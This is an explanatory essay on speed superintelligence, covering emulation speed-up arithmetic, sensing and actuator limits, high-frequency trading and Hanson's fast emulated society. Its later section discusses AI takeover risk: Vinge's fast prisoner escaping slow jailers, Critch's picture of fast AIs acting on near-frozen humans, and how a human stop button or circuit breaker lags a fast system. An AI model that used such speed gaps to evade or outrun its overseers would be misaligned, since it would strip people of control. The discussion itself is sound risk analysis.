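# Speed superintelligence: what it would be like to think thousands or millions of times faster than a human

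## What it means for a mind to run faster than a human

A speed superintelligence is a mind that can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). The usual example is a detailed software copy of one person's brain, running on hardware fast enough for the copy to get through a day's thinking in minutes or less. Nobody has built such a copy, but the case is fairly easy to reason about because the mind has human knowledge and habits and differs only in its speed.

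Bostrom distinguished speed superintelligence from two other forms, collective and quality superintelligence. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence* defines the first as a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many general domains. The forum's entry *Quality superintelligence* defines the second as an intellect at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

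One person working at ten times normal speed can finish some tasks much sooner than ten people at normal speed, even though both can do the same amount of work in an hour. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. The faster person finds it ten times sooner than one person at normal speed would, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner. Much of the search is serial, meaning that each step can't begin until the one before has finished, and extra people don't shorten those steps.

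### Whole brain emulation

Bostrom's simplest case of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation on fast hardware. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the basic idea in three steps. The first is to scan a particular brain in enough detail to record its neurons and the connections between them. The second is to turn the record into a software model, which needs a database of the parts and the local rules for how each part's state changes from one moment to the next. The third is to run the model on a suitable computer. If the model is faithful enough, it will behave essentially like the original brain.

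As Sandberg and Bostrom use the terms, an emulation mimics the internal causes of a system's behavior, whereas a simulation mimics its outward results. They hypothesize that the builders of a brain emulation would need to understand only how the brain's small parts interact, not how the brain produces intelligence. The emulation would do the kind of thing the original person might have done, but it would not follow that person thought for thought, because brains are noisy and probably chaotic.

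An emulation's speed can change for the same reason any program's can. Sandberg and Bostrom describe such a system as x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where the next state depends on the present state x and the input I through a fixed rule f. The variable t only counts steps, so the rule doesn't set how long the machine spends on each one.

Suppose each step of a brain emulation simulates a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity. A computer that takes a tenth of a millisecond to compute each step runs the emulated person at ordinary human speed, and a slower computer runs them slower than a human. A computer that takes 100 nanoseconds per step runs the same person a thousand times faster, with the same thoughts in the same order. To run them a million times faster, it would have to finish each step in a tenth of a nanosecond, which is a fifth of one clock tick on a 2-gigahertz processor.

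Bostrom defines speed superintelligence by what a system can do, so a system could meet the definition whether or not it experiences anything. An account of what a fast life would be *like* for the one living it must also assume that the right computation produces consciousness. Some philosophers and neuroscientists accept that assumption and others reject it, and nobody has established it. Sandberg and Bostrom reserve the term "mind emulation" for a brain emulator good enough to produce the phenomenological effects of a mind, meaning felt experience, but the workshop behind their report did not cover theory of mind.

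### The speed-up factor

The speed-up factor, k, is the number of seconds' worth of human-style thinking that a mind does in one second of clock time. Subjective time is clock time multiplied by k. For a person, k is 1. The values below range from a common assumption in the literature to an extreme found only in thought experiments.

| Speed-up factor k | One clock second becomes | One clock day becomes | A subjective year takes, by the clock |
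|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 2.7 years | 8.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 27 years | 53 minutes |
| 1 million | 11.6 days | 2,700 years | 32 seconds |
| 1 billion | 32 years | 2.7 million years | 0.03 seconds |

Published examples agree with this arithmetic. Bostrom, quoted in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds*, wrote that an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in a few seconds. Three seconds at that speed equal a little over eight hours of human reading, which is about how long a book takes. In *What about the Singularity?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers imagines a laboratory that switches on a human-level AI at noon on Friday, leaves to celebrate and returns at noon on Monday. At a factor of one million, those three days give the machine more than 8,200 years of thinking time.

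Subjective time in this sense is an amount of mental life, not how long that life seems. An hour in a waiting room and an hour in good company feel very different, but they are the same amount of subjective time, since k is 1 in both. Felt duration is how long an experience seems while it is happening, which is also different from how long someone later believes it lasted. These are easy to confuse. *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994) describes beings a million times faster than people, to whom half a minute "might seem as long as one of our years". Multiplying by k gives the right amount of subjective time, but it doesn't establish whether the half-minute would *seem* a year long, which depends on what determines felt duration.

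### Neurons and electronics

The expectation that a mind could run thousands or millions of times faster than a human usually rests on comparing the components of brains and computers. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the peak firing rate of a biological neuron at about 200 times a second and the speed of a modern microprocessor at about 2 billion cycles a second, which is ten million times as fast. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, whereas optical links carry them at about 300 million metres a second, more than two million times as fast. An earlier essay (Bostrom, 2009) gave a rounder figure, saying that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one.

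None of these ratios is the speed-up of a mind, because a processor needs many operations to compute one firing of one neuron. With enough hardware, parallel operations need not slow the emulation down, but serial ones do. A rough estimate of the speed-up, k, is therefore the ratio of switching rates divided by the number of serial operations per firing.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), does this calculation with an assumption meant to be generous to the brain, that each spike takes a thousand transistor operations in series. Dividing the ten million by a thousand leaves a factor of ten thousand. The thousand operations cover the information a spike carries, but not the work of deciding whether the neuron should fire. Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if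 that needed well over a thousand further steps in series, but they know of no consensus on the number. The calculation is reasonable as an argument about what physics permits, and they don't offer it as a forecast for a full simulation of a neuron's chemistry.

The same division gives a speedup of ten million for 2-gigahertz electronics, assuming only one operation per neural event, which no one thinks is enough. A mind running a billion times faster than a human would therefore need parts at least a hundred times faster, or a way of thinking that takes fewer steps than the brain's.

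A chip's clock rate overstates how fast an AI running on it can think. The forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives the example of the A100, an Nvidia processor that runs at up to 1.41 billion cycles a second. Matrix multiplication, the basic operation of present-day neural networks, took the A100 at least 4.5 microseconds or so, which is more than 6,000 cycles. A multiplication large enough to keep the chip busy took around 100 microseconds, and a large network performs many of these in sequence. A commenter replied that this delay reflects cost more than physics. By the commenter's estimate, a network the size of GPT-3.5 could run about a million times faster than a brain if every connection had its own multiplying circuit, though this would take some 310,000 times the silicon in an H100, a later Nvidia chip. Another contributor doubted that signals could cross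 so much silicon quickly enough. The post's figures for language models date from about 2024 and are now outdated, but its objection to inferring speed of thought from clock rate still holds.

The achievable speed also depends on how detailed the brain model must be. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a brain modelled as a network of spiking neurons would take about 10^18 operations a second at human speed, and one modelled down to its electrophysiology about 10^22. Running either model k times faster takes k times as many operations a second. If only the more detailed model behaves like the person, a computer would run that person ten thousand times slower than it could run the spiking-neuron model.

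The human brain is a reason not to infer a mind's speed from the speed of its parts. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour has an information throughput of about 10 bits a second, while the senses gather around a billion. They call the gap unexplained. An emulation would inherit it because it copies the brain's organisation. At a speedup of k = 1 million, the emulation would put out about 10 million bits per second of real time, about a hundredth of what a human's senses take in.

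### History of the idea

The idea of a mind that runs faster than a human's is older than computers. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James reported a version by the naturalist Karl Ernst von Baer. James asks the reader to suppose that people could note 10,000 separate events in a second instead of barely 10. If a life still held the same number of impressions, it would last less than a month. A person living it would know nothing of the change of seasons and would see the sun stand still in the sky. This is a thousandfold speed-up, and eighty years divided by a thousand is about 29 days.

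Later writers came to the subject through forecasts about computers. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, pictured machines joining the community of computer scientists and helping to make computing cheaper, so that the same money buys more machines. The size of the community, c, grows at the rate dc/dt = Rx, where R is spending and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. In turn, x improves at a rate proportional to the size of the community, d(ln x)/dt = Ac. Under one assumption about spending, c reaches infinity after about eleven years, which Solomonoff took as a sign that the equations break down before then. The number of researchers multiplies in this model, but none of them has to think faster.

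Yudkowsky made the same argument about speed in 1996. If computing speed doubles every two years of *work*, and the workers are programs, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The total time approaches four years but never exceeds it.

The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *The Age of Robots* (1993), expected intelligent machinery to conduct its affairs "on an ever faster, ever smaller scale". In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished how fast a mind thinks from how well it thinks. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and still use their results. Vinge responded by asking the reader to imagine being locked up at home by jailers who think a million times slower. He thought the prisoner would surely find a way out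 after some years of their own time. At that factor, the prisoner could plan for ten years while a little over five minutes passed for the jailers.

Vinge called a mind that is merely faster than a human's "weak superhumanity" and did not think it the most important kind. He asked whether, if a dog's mind ran at very high speed, a thousand years of dog life would add up to one human insight. "Strong superhumanity", in his scheme, required more than speed. Bostrom's distinction between speed and quality superintelligence is nearly the same. His late-1990s essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* mostly compared the raw computing power of processors and brains, and his 2014 book later made speed a separate category.

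### Mind and surroundings

A faster mind would not necessarily experience anything unusual. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considers a society of software people living in a virtual environment that runs on the same computer they do. If the computer gets faster and speeds up the people and their surroundings equally, they cannot tell. A virtual kettle that took four minutes to boil by the virtual clock still takes four minutes by that clock, though at k = 1,000 only about a quarter of a second passes outside. The people could detect the change only if they could see the physical world, which would appear to have slowed down.

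What life is like for a fast mind depends mostly on its speed relative to whatever it is dealing with. An emulation running at 10,000 times human speed leads an ordinary social life among others running at the same speed. To that emulation, one running at 1,000 times human speed seems ten times too slow, and a biological human seems 10,000 times too slow.

According to Hutter, speeding up only the surroundings is the same as slowing down the agent, which then gets more information for each decision but has less time to think about it. Hutter compares this to slow colleagues who suddenly start to answer promptly. Speeding up only the agent makes observations scarce and leaves it plenty of time to think about each one. If a colleague takes one minute to answer a question, an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed experiences the wait as about a week. It may well use that time to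 reach a better decision than a human would have made in the minute. Hutter expects the extra thought to help, but suspects, with less confidence, that there is a limit to how much an agent can do with so little information.

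## Seeing and acting at ten thousand times human speed: Bostrom's falling teacup

Bostrom's best-known illustration of a fast mind is a dropped teacup. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Milan reproduces, he asks the reader to imagine thinking 10,000 times faster than normal while a friend who is still flesh and blood drops a cup. The reader could watch it fall towards the carpet "over the course of several hours". Awareness of the accident would spread through the friend's brain and out along the nerves, until the friend's body looked like "a frozen oops". The reader would have time to order a replacement cup, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.

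Several hours is an overestimate for an ordinary drop. An object dropped from a height h lands after √(2h/g) seconds, where g, the acceleration due to gravity, is 9.8 m/s². A one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, which at 10,000 times human speed becomes about 4,500 subjective seconds, or an hour and a quarter. For the fall to last even three subjective hours, the friend would have to drop the cup from nearly six metres up.

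For most of that hour and a quarter, the cup would hardly seem to move. It falls less than two centimetres in the first ten subjective minutes, and for the first half hour it would appear to move more slowly than the tip of a ten-centimetre minute hand does to a human. Just before it lands, it is travelling at 4.4 metres a second, or less than half a millimetre per subjective second. But cracks run through brittle materials at more than a kilometre a second, so the cup would shatter in under one subjective second. The sound would take another subjective minute and a half to cross three metres of air.

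People take about a fifth of a second to react to something they see, which is 33 minutes to the fast mind. The cup falls 20 centimetres in that time, so the friend's "oops" would start to form before the cup lands, as Bostrom describes, but the fast mind would see little of it in the first half hour. If the friend then spoke a three-second sentence, the fast mind would wait more than eight hours for the end of it.

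The errands are possible, with some care. If the shop's computer answers each message in 50 milliseconds, every exchange takes more than eight subjective minutes. An order that needs five exchanges would barely go through before the cup hit the floor, and next-day delivery would take 27 subjective years. The papers would have to be on the mind's own machine already, because a web page that loads in half a second would arrive after the cup had landed.

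### Dim light and noise

Bostrom assumes that the fast mind can see the cup clearly. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), Anders Sandberg, co-author of the technical report on brain emulation, gives reasons to doubt this, writing that the world is "dim and noisy" to a fast sensor. If light reaches a sensor with intensity I and the sensor takes f samples a second, each sample collects only I/f units of energy.

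Suppose the fast mind wants 60 pictures per subjective second, about the rate of smooth video. At k = 10,000, that means 600,000 pictures per clock second. Each exposure can last at most 1.7 microseconds (millionths of a second), so it gathers a ten-thousandth of the light an ordinary camera does in one frame at 60 frames a second. A street in full midday sun would look about as dark as it does to us at dusk. An ordinary living room in the evening would look several times darker than a field under a full moon.

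Noise is the harder problem. Light arrives as separate particles, called photons, at random moments. When a sensor expects N photons in an exposure, the actual count typically differs from N by about √N, which physicists call Poisson noise. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons per frame at 60 frames a second therefore has an error of about 1 per cent. At 600,000 frames a second, the same pixel collects one photon per frame on average and none in 37 per cent of frames, so a plain white wall would look like a mass of flickering specks.

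Sandberg says that fast sensors need intense, high-frequency signals or a broad sensitivity. Brighter lamps would work, as would a lens a hundred times wider, which gathers ten thousand times as much light. For a four-millimetre pupil, that means an opening 40 centimetres across.

The fast mind could also add frames together. Summing 10,000 of them gives an ordinary, clean picture, but only once every 167 subjective seconds. The carpet and furniture would look fine, but the cup, near the end of its fall, moves seven centimetres during such an exposure and would smear. A sensible visual system would average the still parts of the scene over many frames and accept noise in the moving parts, including the cup, which the mind most wants to see.

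Many lamps on a 50-hertz mains supply pulse 100 times a second, too fast for people to notice. At k = 10,000, each pulse lasts 100 subjective seconds, so the room would slowly brighten and fade. A television that changes its picture 60 times a second would look like a series of stills, each lasting nearly three minutes.

Hearing would fail more completely than sight. People hear sounds from roughly 20 to 20,000 vibrations a second. A mind with human hearing, sped up 10,000 times, would hear from 200,000 to 200 million, and air absorbs sounds that high within a short distance. Speech is far below that range, so the fast mind would sense the friend's sentence only as a slow drift in air pressure. To hear the words, it would have to record the sentence and replay it at 10,000 times the speed. It would wait eight subjective hours for the friend to finish, and the replay would then last three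 subjective seconds.

### Bodies and actuators

Seeing the cup fall at ten thousand times human speed is easier than moving at that speed to catch it. A movement over a distance d in a time T has a speed proportional to d/T and an acceleration proportional to d/T². Doing the same movement k times faster replaces T with T/k, so the speed rises by a factor of k and the acceleration by k². Force is mass times acceleration, so it also rises by k². Power is force times speed, so it rises by k³.

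A person who reaches half a metre in half a second moves the arm at an average of 1 metre a second. The arm starts and finishes at rest, so its peak speed is about 2 metres a second. The table assumes a 4-kilogram arm that speeds up steadily for the first half of the reach, and gives the average power over that half.

| Speed-up factor k | Peak speed | Acceleration | Energy of motion | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
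| 1 | 2 m/s | 8 m/s² | 8 joules | 32 watts |
| 10 | 20 m/s | 800 m/s² | 800 joules | 32 kilowatts |
| 100 | 200 m/s | 80,000 m/s² | 80 kilojoules | 32 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 20 km/s | 800 million m/s² | 800 megajoules | 32 terawatts |

At k = 10,000 the hand would travel at nearly twice the speed needed to escape the Earth. It would carry as much energy as about 190 kilograms of TNT, and for 25 microseconds the arm would draw more power than all of humanity uses on average. No material could survive this. Even a half-metre rod of strong steel, pulled straight along its length, would break under its own inertia at about k = 180, and a real arm also has to bend and carry a hand.

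A fast mind in a human-sized body could therefore move only at roughly human speed. It would also have to wait between sending a command and getting the response, a delay called latency. If the actuator (the part to be moved) has length L and signals travel at speed v, the command takes L/v seconds to arrive and the reply takes as long to return, so the latency is 2L/v seconds. A mind that runs f cycles a second goes through 2Lf/v cycles in that time. Sandberg's paper prints the formula with f in the denominator, which would make the delay shrink as the processor got faster. This must be a misprint, since the surrounding sentence describes the opposite.

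The formula assumes that the actuator responds instantly. For many physical systems, the response time also grows with length, so Sandberg adds a term for sluggishness, K, measured in seconds per metre. The full delay in cycles is then (2/v + K)Lf.

If a cycle of thought takes one two-hundredth of a subjective second, to match the peak firing rate of neurons, a mind at k = 10,000 runs 2 million cycles per clock second. With a half-metre arm and electronic signals travelling at 200,000 kilometres a second, the round-trip signal delay is a negligible hundredth of a cycle. Nerve fibres carrying signals at 100 metres a second would raise it to 20,000 cycles, or 100 subjective seconds. If the arm itself takes 50 milliseconds to respond, that adds 100,000 cycles, more than eight subjective minutes. Replacing nerves with wires would remove the signal delay but not the arm's response time, though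 a smaller body would shorten that.

If a robot arm needs 0.25 seconds to reach the falling teacup, a person controlling it would first lose 0.2 seconds reacting. The catch would come 0.45 seconds after the slip, just above the carpet, if at all. A mind 10,000 times faster would start the arm almost immediately and catch the cup after 0.25 seconds, which is only 1.8 times faster than the person.

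The fast mind would probably make a better catch, too. It has about 40 subjective minutes while the arm moves, but with a response time of 50 milliseconds, it can correct the arm's course and see the result only about five times. Between corrections it has ample time to think but cannot act, and such waits are part of why Bostrom expects fast minds to prefer virtual environments.

A fast mind could get more done by controlling many slow bodies. Running one arm 10,000 times faster takes a trillion times the power, whereas running 10,000 ordinary arms takes only 10,000 times the power, about 320 kilowatts in the example above. The mind could give each arm one subjective second of attention per clock second, as much as a person gives their own arm. This works for picking fruit or staffing a warehouse, but it doesn't help with the cup, because 10,000 ordinary hands reach it no sooner than one.

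### Automated trading

Financial markets already have machines that act thousands of times faster than people. Exchanges replaced their trading floors with matching engines, programs that pair offers to buy with offers to sell. According to Sandberg, delays fell from about a second at the turn of the century to milliseconds by 2010. These machines are far less intelligent than humans, so they are evidence about fast action but not about fast minds in general.

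In what economists call latency arbitrage, firms compete purely on speed. If the price of a share index jumps in Chicago, offers posted elsewhere to trade related shares at the old prices are suddenly out of date. Some firms rush to trade against those offers while the firms that posted them rush to cancel. An exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order it receives them, so the firm whose message arrives first benefits, even if everyone learned the news at the same instant.

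Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. Public market records list only successful trades and cancellations, so they don't show who lost a race. The economists obtained all 2.2 billion messages between traders and the exchange over nine weeks of 2015, including failed attempts. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel orders for the same share at the same price, some succeeded and some failed, and the messages came too close together for one to be a response to another.

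The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest British companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. Most often the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds; the median gap was 46 microseconds and the mean 79. All of a share's races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22 per cent of trading by value. In about 4 per cent of races, the message that reached the exchange second still won because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

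If Bostrom's emulation kept the human reaction time of a fifth of a second, it would react in 20 microseconds at k = 10,000. That would have made it roughly as fast as the best machines in London in 2015. The fastest reaction that Aquilina and colleagues found took 29 microseconds, about 12 of which came from the slower arrival of the public data feed.

A mind with human reflexes running ten thousand times faster than a person would lose badly to today's fastest trading firms. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) reports response times on Eurex, the German company's derivatives exchange. The exchange's own equipment imposes a minimum of 2,787 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) between sending out a piece of market news and receiving a reply. In the busiest products, around ten firms reply in under 2,830 nanoseconds, so they add at most 43 nanoseconds themselves.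 The mind would have to run nearly five million times faster than a person to match that.

Firms achieve such times partly by starting to reply before they know the news. The first bits of a message reach a trader up to 100 nanoseconds before the price and quantity do. According to Deutsche Börse, the fastest participants start sending an order when the first bit arrives and read the rest of the message as the order goes out. If the news is uninteresting, they change the order's address while sending it, and a network switch discards it. The exchange set up the discard address in 2020 because these speculative orders were adding load to its system. It also cuts its customers' cables to within 35 centimetres of the same length, a distance a signal covers in 1.75 nanoseconds.

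43 nanoseconds doesn't leave time for much thought. *Nanosecond Microstructure*, by Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp, uses data from January to August 2025 to sort the traders in a major European index future by reaction time. The fastest group relies on field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the owner can rewire for one task. These apply simple rules, such as acting when a price crosses a threshold, and can't run complex algorithms. Traders who use software to forecast short-term price movements are in a slower group, which aims to react within a few microseconds. So the fastest traders give up intelligence for speed. An emulation would have the opposite problem, because it would use an entire human mind to make a decision that only requires comparing two numbers.

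A fast trader also can't act on news that hasn't arrived. In *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, Maciejewski (2026) studied more than a year of data from a Chicago futures market. The matching engine often processes successive transactions within a fraction of a microsecond, but the exchange publishes at most one packet of data about every 7.5 microseconds. A receiver that processes each packet in less time than that never falls behind. An even faster receiver may respond to a packet first, but it won't get the next one any sooner.

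Communicating over a distance takes longer. The computers of the two main New York exchanges, NASDAQ and NYSE, are 56.3 kilometres apart. According to *Operational criteria for quantum advantage in latency-constrained nonlocal games* (2026), a signal needs at least 188 microseconds to cross that gap, while a trader's local decision takes only a few. A mind at k = 10,000 that sent a question to the other site would wait almost four subjective seconds for an answer.

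Sometimes the winner is the trader whose data arrives sooner. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) compares two ways of getting American share prices. Firms that buy data directly from the exchanges see a change within tens of microseconds. In a sample from 2015 and 2016, those using the official combined feed saw it after about 1,128 microseconds. Some private trading venues, called dark pools, take their prices from elsewhere, and those prices can be out of date. High-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96 to 99 per cent of the trades made at stale prices. Someone thinking ten thousand times faster than a human, but relying on the combined feed, would have waited about 11 subjective seconds to see the change.

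The average race in London was worth only about £2 to the winner, and in around a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later. But there were so many races that Aquilina and colleagues estimated the total at about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races and also lost more than 80 per cent, since nobody else was fast enough to come close.

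Much of this spending on speed cancels out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which every firm must pay for speed or lose money to faster rivals, and the firms end up paying without gaining on one another. The same review credits algorithmic trading with narrowing the gap between buying and selling prices, so automation has helped investors even if the last few microseconds haven't. Those microseconds are valuable partly because exchanges serve whoever comes first. An exchange could instead collect orders for a short interval and settle them together, which economists call a frequent batch auction. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would reduce the market's cost of liquidity, a measure of trading costs, by 17 per cent.

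Speed can also make decisions worse. In 2013 the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the 1973 Yom Kippur War, and the price of oil jumped. Sandberg uses this to show that when a quick response is an advantage, checking a signal takes too long, and once prices are moving it can be irrational to act only on what is true. A fast mind could in principle check more in the same time if the facts were available. Otherwise it could only wait or guess. Sandberg thinks the real limit on the speed of a decision is how much uncertainty is acceptable.

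Outside such races, speed often matters only up to a threshold. A car's airbag controller has 15 to 30 milliseconds from the start of a crash to decide whether to fire. Sandberg points out that electronics could already do this in the early 1970s, and that faster computers have since mostly made the decision more sophisticated. Firing the airbag within a microsecond would not protect people any better, but a faster controller can use the spare time to distinguish a crash from a pothole.

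### The human side of the speed gap

To a speed superintelligence, people would also seem to move in slow motion, like the falling teacup. In *slow motion videos as ai risk intuition pumps*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes explaining the danger of advanced AI with a video shot by a high-speed camera on a train pulling into a station. The people on the platform look almost like statues. Critch then asks the viewer to imagine AI systems deciding and acting 10 million times faster than people for a year, surrounded by "nearly-stationary plant-like or rock-like" humans.

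This is a fair picture of what such a mind would see. One commenter calculated from the filming and playback rates that the video is about 26 times slower than life, not 100 times as the discussion had assumed. At a speedup of 10,000, a person walking past would seem to cover half a metre in a subjective hour. At 10 million, they would advance just over a centimetre in a subjective day, about as fast as a seedling grows. But 10 million is how much faster transistors are than neurons, not how much faster a mind would think, as the previous section explained.

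Critch tried the comparison on about 30 people, half of whom saw the video, and reports that those who saw it spent longer thinking of their own ways for things to go wrong. This is one person's impression from conversations. It suggests that the video is persuasive, but doesn't show whether its message is true.

Several commenters objected that the AI's actions would not speed up along with its thoughts. One gave the example of a military drone that normally waits for a human operator's permission to fire. An AI could remove that wait, but making the drone move 100 times faster would take at least 10,000 times the energy and, by the k³ rule, a million times the power, which no existing drone could supply. The objection seems right. Critch's fast AI would also have to build the machinery for taking humans apart, and the machinery to make that machinery, in factories that run on clock time.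 If construction took a year, people would have the full year to notice it, even though a mind at k = 10,000 would have ten thousand subjective years to plan.

Other commenters replied that a fast AI could still have plenty of advantages in slow surroundings. It could hold thousands of telephone conversations at once, giving each its full attention and thinking over every sentence before saying it. Each call would go at human speed, much like the 10,000 arms. Where people slow a system down, whoever gives them less of a say gains an edge over competitors, so the bottleneck may not last. This account of the danger is more realistic than the picture of bodies moving at a blur. Physical events happen at a familiar pace, but people have too little time to understand what is behind them.

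Sandberg separates two problems. The first is a "cybernetic gap", a difference in speed between a process and its controller. A controller must notice a change, work out a response and carry it out before the situation changes again. Late corrections can make matters worse, just as a boat swings from side to side when the person steering turns the rudder too late. If a person kept a finger on the stop button of a system running at k = 10,000, 33 subjective minutes would pass for the system between the first sign of trouble and the press. If two people talked it over for a minute first, the system would have a subjective week.

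Automatic controls can close this gap. Some stock exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading when the market meets preset conditions. Sandberg warns that these give a false sense of security, because they stop the events their designers described but may let anything else through. Watching prices and volumes makes sense, for instance, but can miss a subtle change in how different shares move together, which may be the real warning of a crisis.

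The second problem is an "ethical gap" between the speed of machines and the speed at which people can decide what they want the machines to do. A perfect stop button doesn't solve it, because somebody still has to judge when to press it. In one of Sandberg's examples, which doesn't involve AI, a nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just enough time for a telephone call between leaders. Between Islamabad and Delhi it takes about five minutes. An adviser at k = 10,000 could think for 35 subjective days in that time, but the leaders would still have only five minutes to hear the advice and decide whether to trust it.

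They could hand the decision to the adviser. That would remove the delay, but they would have to trust a judgement they had no time to examine. Sandberg expects automation to work best for routine, well-specified parts of government, and worries that officials will come to favour those parts over the slow, messy ones that need intelligence. He notes that governments can also slow the machines down, for example by requiring stock exchanges to delay every order.

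## A society at a thousand times human speed: Hanson's emulations

In *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018), the economist Robin Hanson describes a whole society of fast minds. He supposes that sometime in the next century or so, companies learn to emulate human brains cheaply. They scan a few hundred very productive people and make as many copies of each as employers will pay for. These copies, called ems, soon do nearly all paid work, for wages close to the cost of running them. A typical em, which Hanson calls a kilo-em, runs about a thousand times faster than a human.

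Hanson assumes this one technology and then applies standard physics, economics and social science to work out what would follow. Where he needs a number, he picks the most likely value or one that is simple to reason with. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He also assumes that brains remain too poorly understood for anyone to redesign, so an em still has the habits and feelings of a person.

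Hanson's analysis depends on a long chain of inferences, many of which could be wrong. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016), quotes Hanson's estimate that the analysis will usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if its key assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent allowing for the chance that they don't. Some of the conclusions about speed are more likely to be right, because they depend on little more than geometry and the speed of light.

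### The price of speed

Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise in proportion to its speed, up to about a million times human speed, because brains are highly parallel, with billions of slow neurons working at once. To run an em a thousand times faster, its owner can buy a thousand times as many processors and give each one a thousandth as much of the brain to simulate. The em then costs a thousand times as much per clock hour but gets a thousand times as many subjective hours, so each subjective hour costs the same.

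Hanson calls the highest speed at which this holds the "top cheap" speed. In the chapter *Scales*, he estimates it in two ways. The first compares signal speeds, as Bostrom did, and gives a speed-up of one million to 300 million. The second starts from the fastest circuits, which switch about 10 billion times faster than a neuron reacts. If a program could compute one neuron's firing in the time such a circuit takes to switch 10,000 times, the em would run about a million times faster than a human.

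The second estimate relies on the fastest switches ever built, and Hanson notes that energy and cooling may make them too expensive. On an ordinary 2-gigahertz processor, 10,000 cycles take five microseconds, so the same program would give a speed-up of about 4,000, which is still enough for a kilo-em.

The cost of an emulation probably rises faster than its speed, because its processors have to exchange signals. Suppose each processor simulates a cube of brain tissue. At k times the speed, its cube has 1/k of the volume and therefore 1/k^(2/3) of the surface, but signals cross each patch of surface k times as often. The traffic for each processor therefore grows by a factor of k^(1/3), which is 10 at k = 1,000 and 100 at k = 1,000,000. The brain's long-distance fibres would add more traffic. Hanson accepts that costs eventually rise faster than speed, and estimates that no amount of money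 could buy more than perhaps a billion times human speed.

There is also a lower limit to useful speed. An em at half speed needs half the computing power but just as much memory to store its brain. Slowing down therefore stops saving much money once memory becomes the main cost (Grace 2015, *Time flies when robots rule the earth*). Hanson estimated from the prices of memory and processors that this happens at about a ten-billionth of human speed, at which an em running since the universe began would have experienced just over a year. His range was from a millionth to a hundred-trillionth of human speed.

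### Choosing a speed

If a subjective hour costs about the same at any speed, it isn't obvious why an em would run at a thousand times human speed rather than a million. Hanson lists seven considerations that determine which speed is worth paying for.

An em's best speed depends partly on what it controls and whom it works with. An em that controls a physical machine needs reactions about as quick as the machine's. In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson gives the example of a supertanker, which a slow mind can steer well. A faster mind would cost more to run and would only experience a longer wait for the ship to turn. Ems who talk to each other a lot do better if they run at the same speed, and those who deal with humans will run at close to human speed. The faster an em runs, the closer its colleagues have to be, because the same signal delay seems longer to a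 faster mind.

The other four favour running faster. Speed helps in a race against a rival, or on a project so long that the economy would change a lot before it was finished. In a negotiation, the faster side can out-think the slower one. Two jobs that need close coordination may go better if one em does both at double speed, even though it must switch between them and may be less skilled at one. An em can also take its time off at high speed. In Hanson's example, a worker takes a full subjective day off and is back at the desk in two minutes. At a constant price per subjective hour, this holiday costs no more than a slow one.

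Coordination matters most in management. Hanson's talk describes a firm of 341 people in which every four have a boss, every four bosses have a boss, and so on to the top. A single em running 21 times faster than the rest could replace the top 21 managers, which would eliminate the meetings among them. Its subordinates would speed up for the length of any meeting with it. By the same reasoning, one very fast em, or a small team, might spend a subjective lifetime writing a single large piece of software.

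The example doesn't explain why the other 320 employees should stay slow. If everyone ran 16 times faster, 21 ems could do almost the same work in the same time with only about a fifteenth of the memory. Hanson has replied that faster ems must live closer together, on more expensive land, and that most tasks need doing at a particular time, with little reward for finishing much sooner. The second reply is stronger, since an em that works quickly and then waits for a customer or a machine must still pay to run while it waits, unless it slows down. Slow workers also make sense if the firm needs 256 different skills rather than 256 workers with the same skill.

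Hanson expects these pressures to produce clusters of ems at a few standard speeds, each about eight times faster than the one below. When ems at neighboring speeds talk, one minute of speech from the slower em lasts about eight subjective minutes for the faster one. In the chapter *Variations*, he estimates that most ems would run within a factor of four of a thousand times human speed.

### Changing speed

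An em changes speed by moving to different hardware. As Hanson describes it, the old machine reads out the em's mental state as bits, and a compatible machine loads them and continues from the same state. An em might not need to move for a short burst of extra speed if its hardware can absorb some extra heat before having to cool down.

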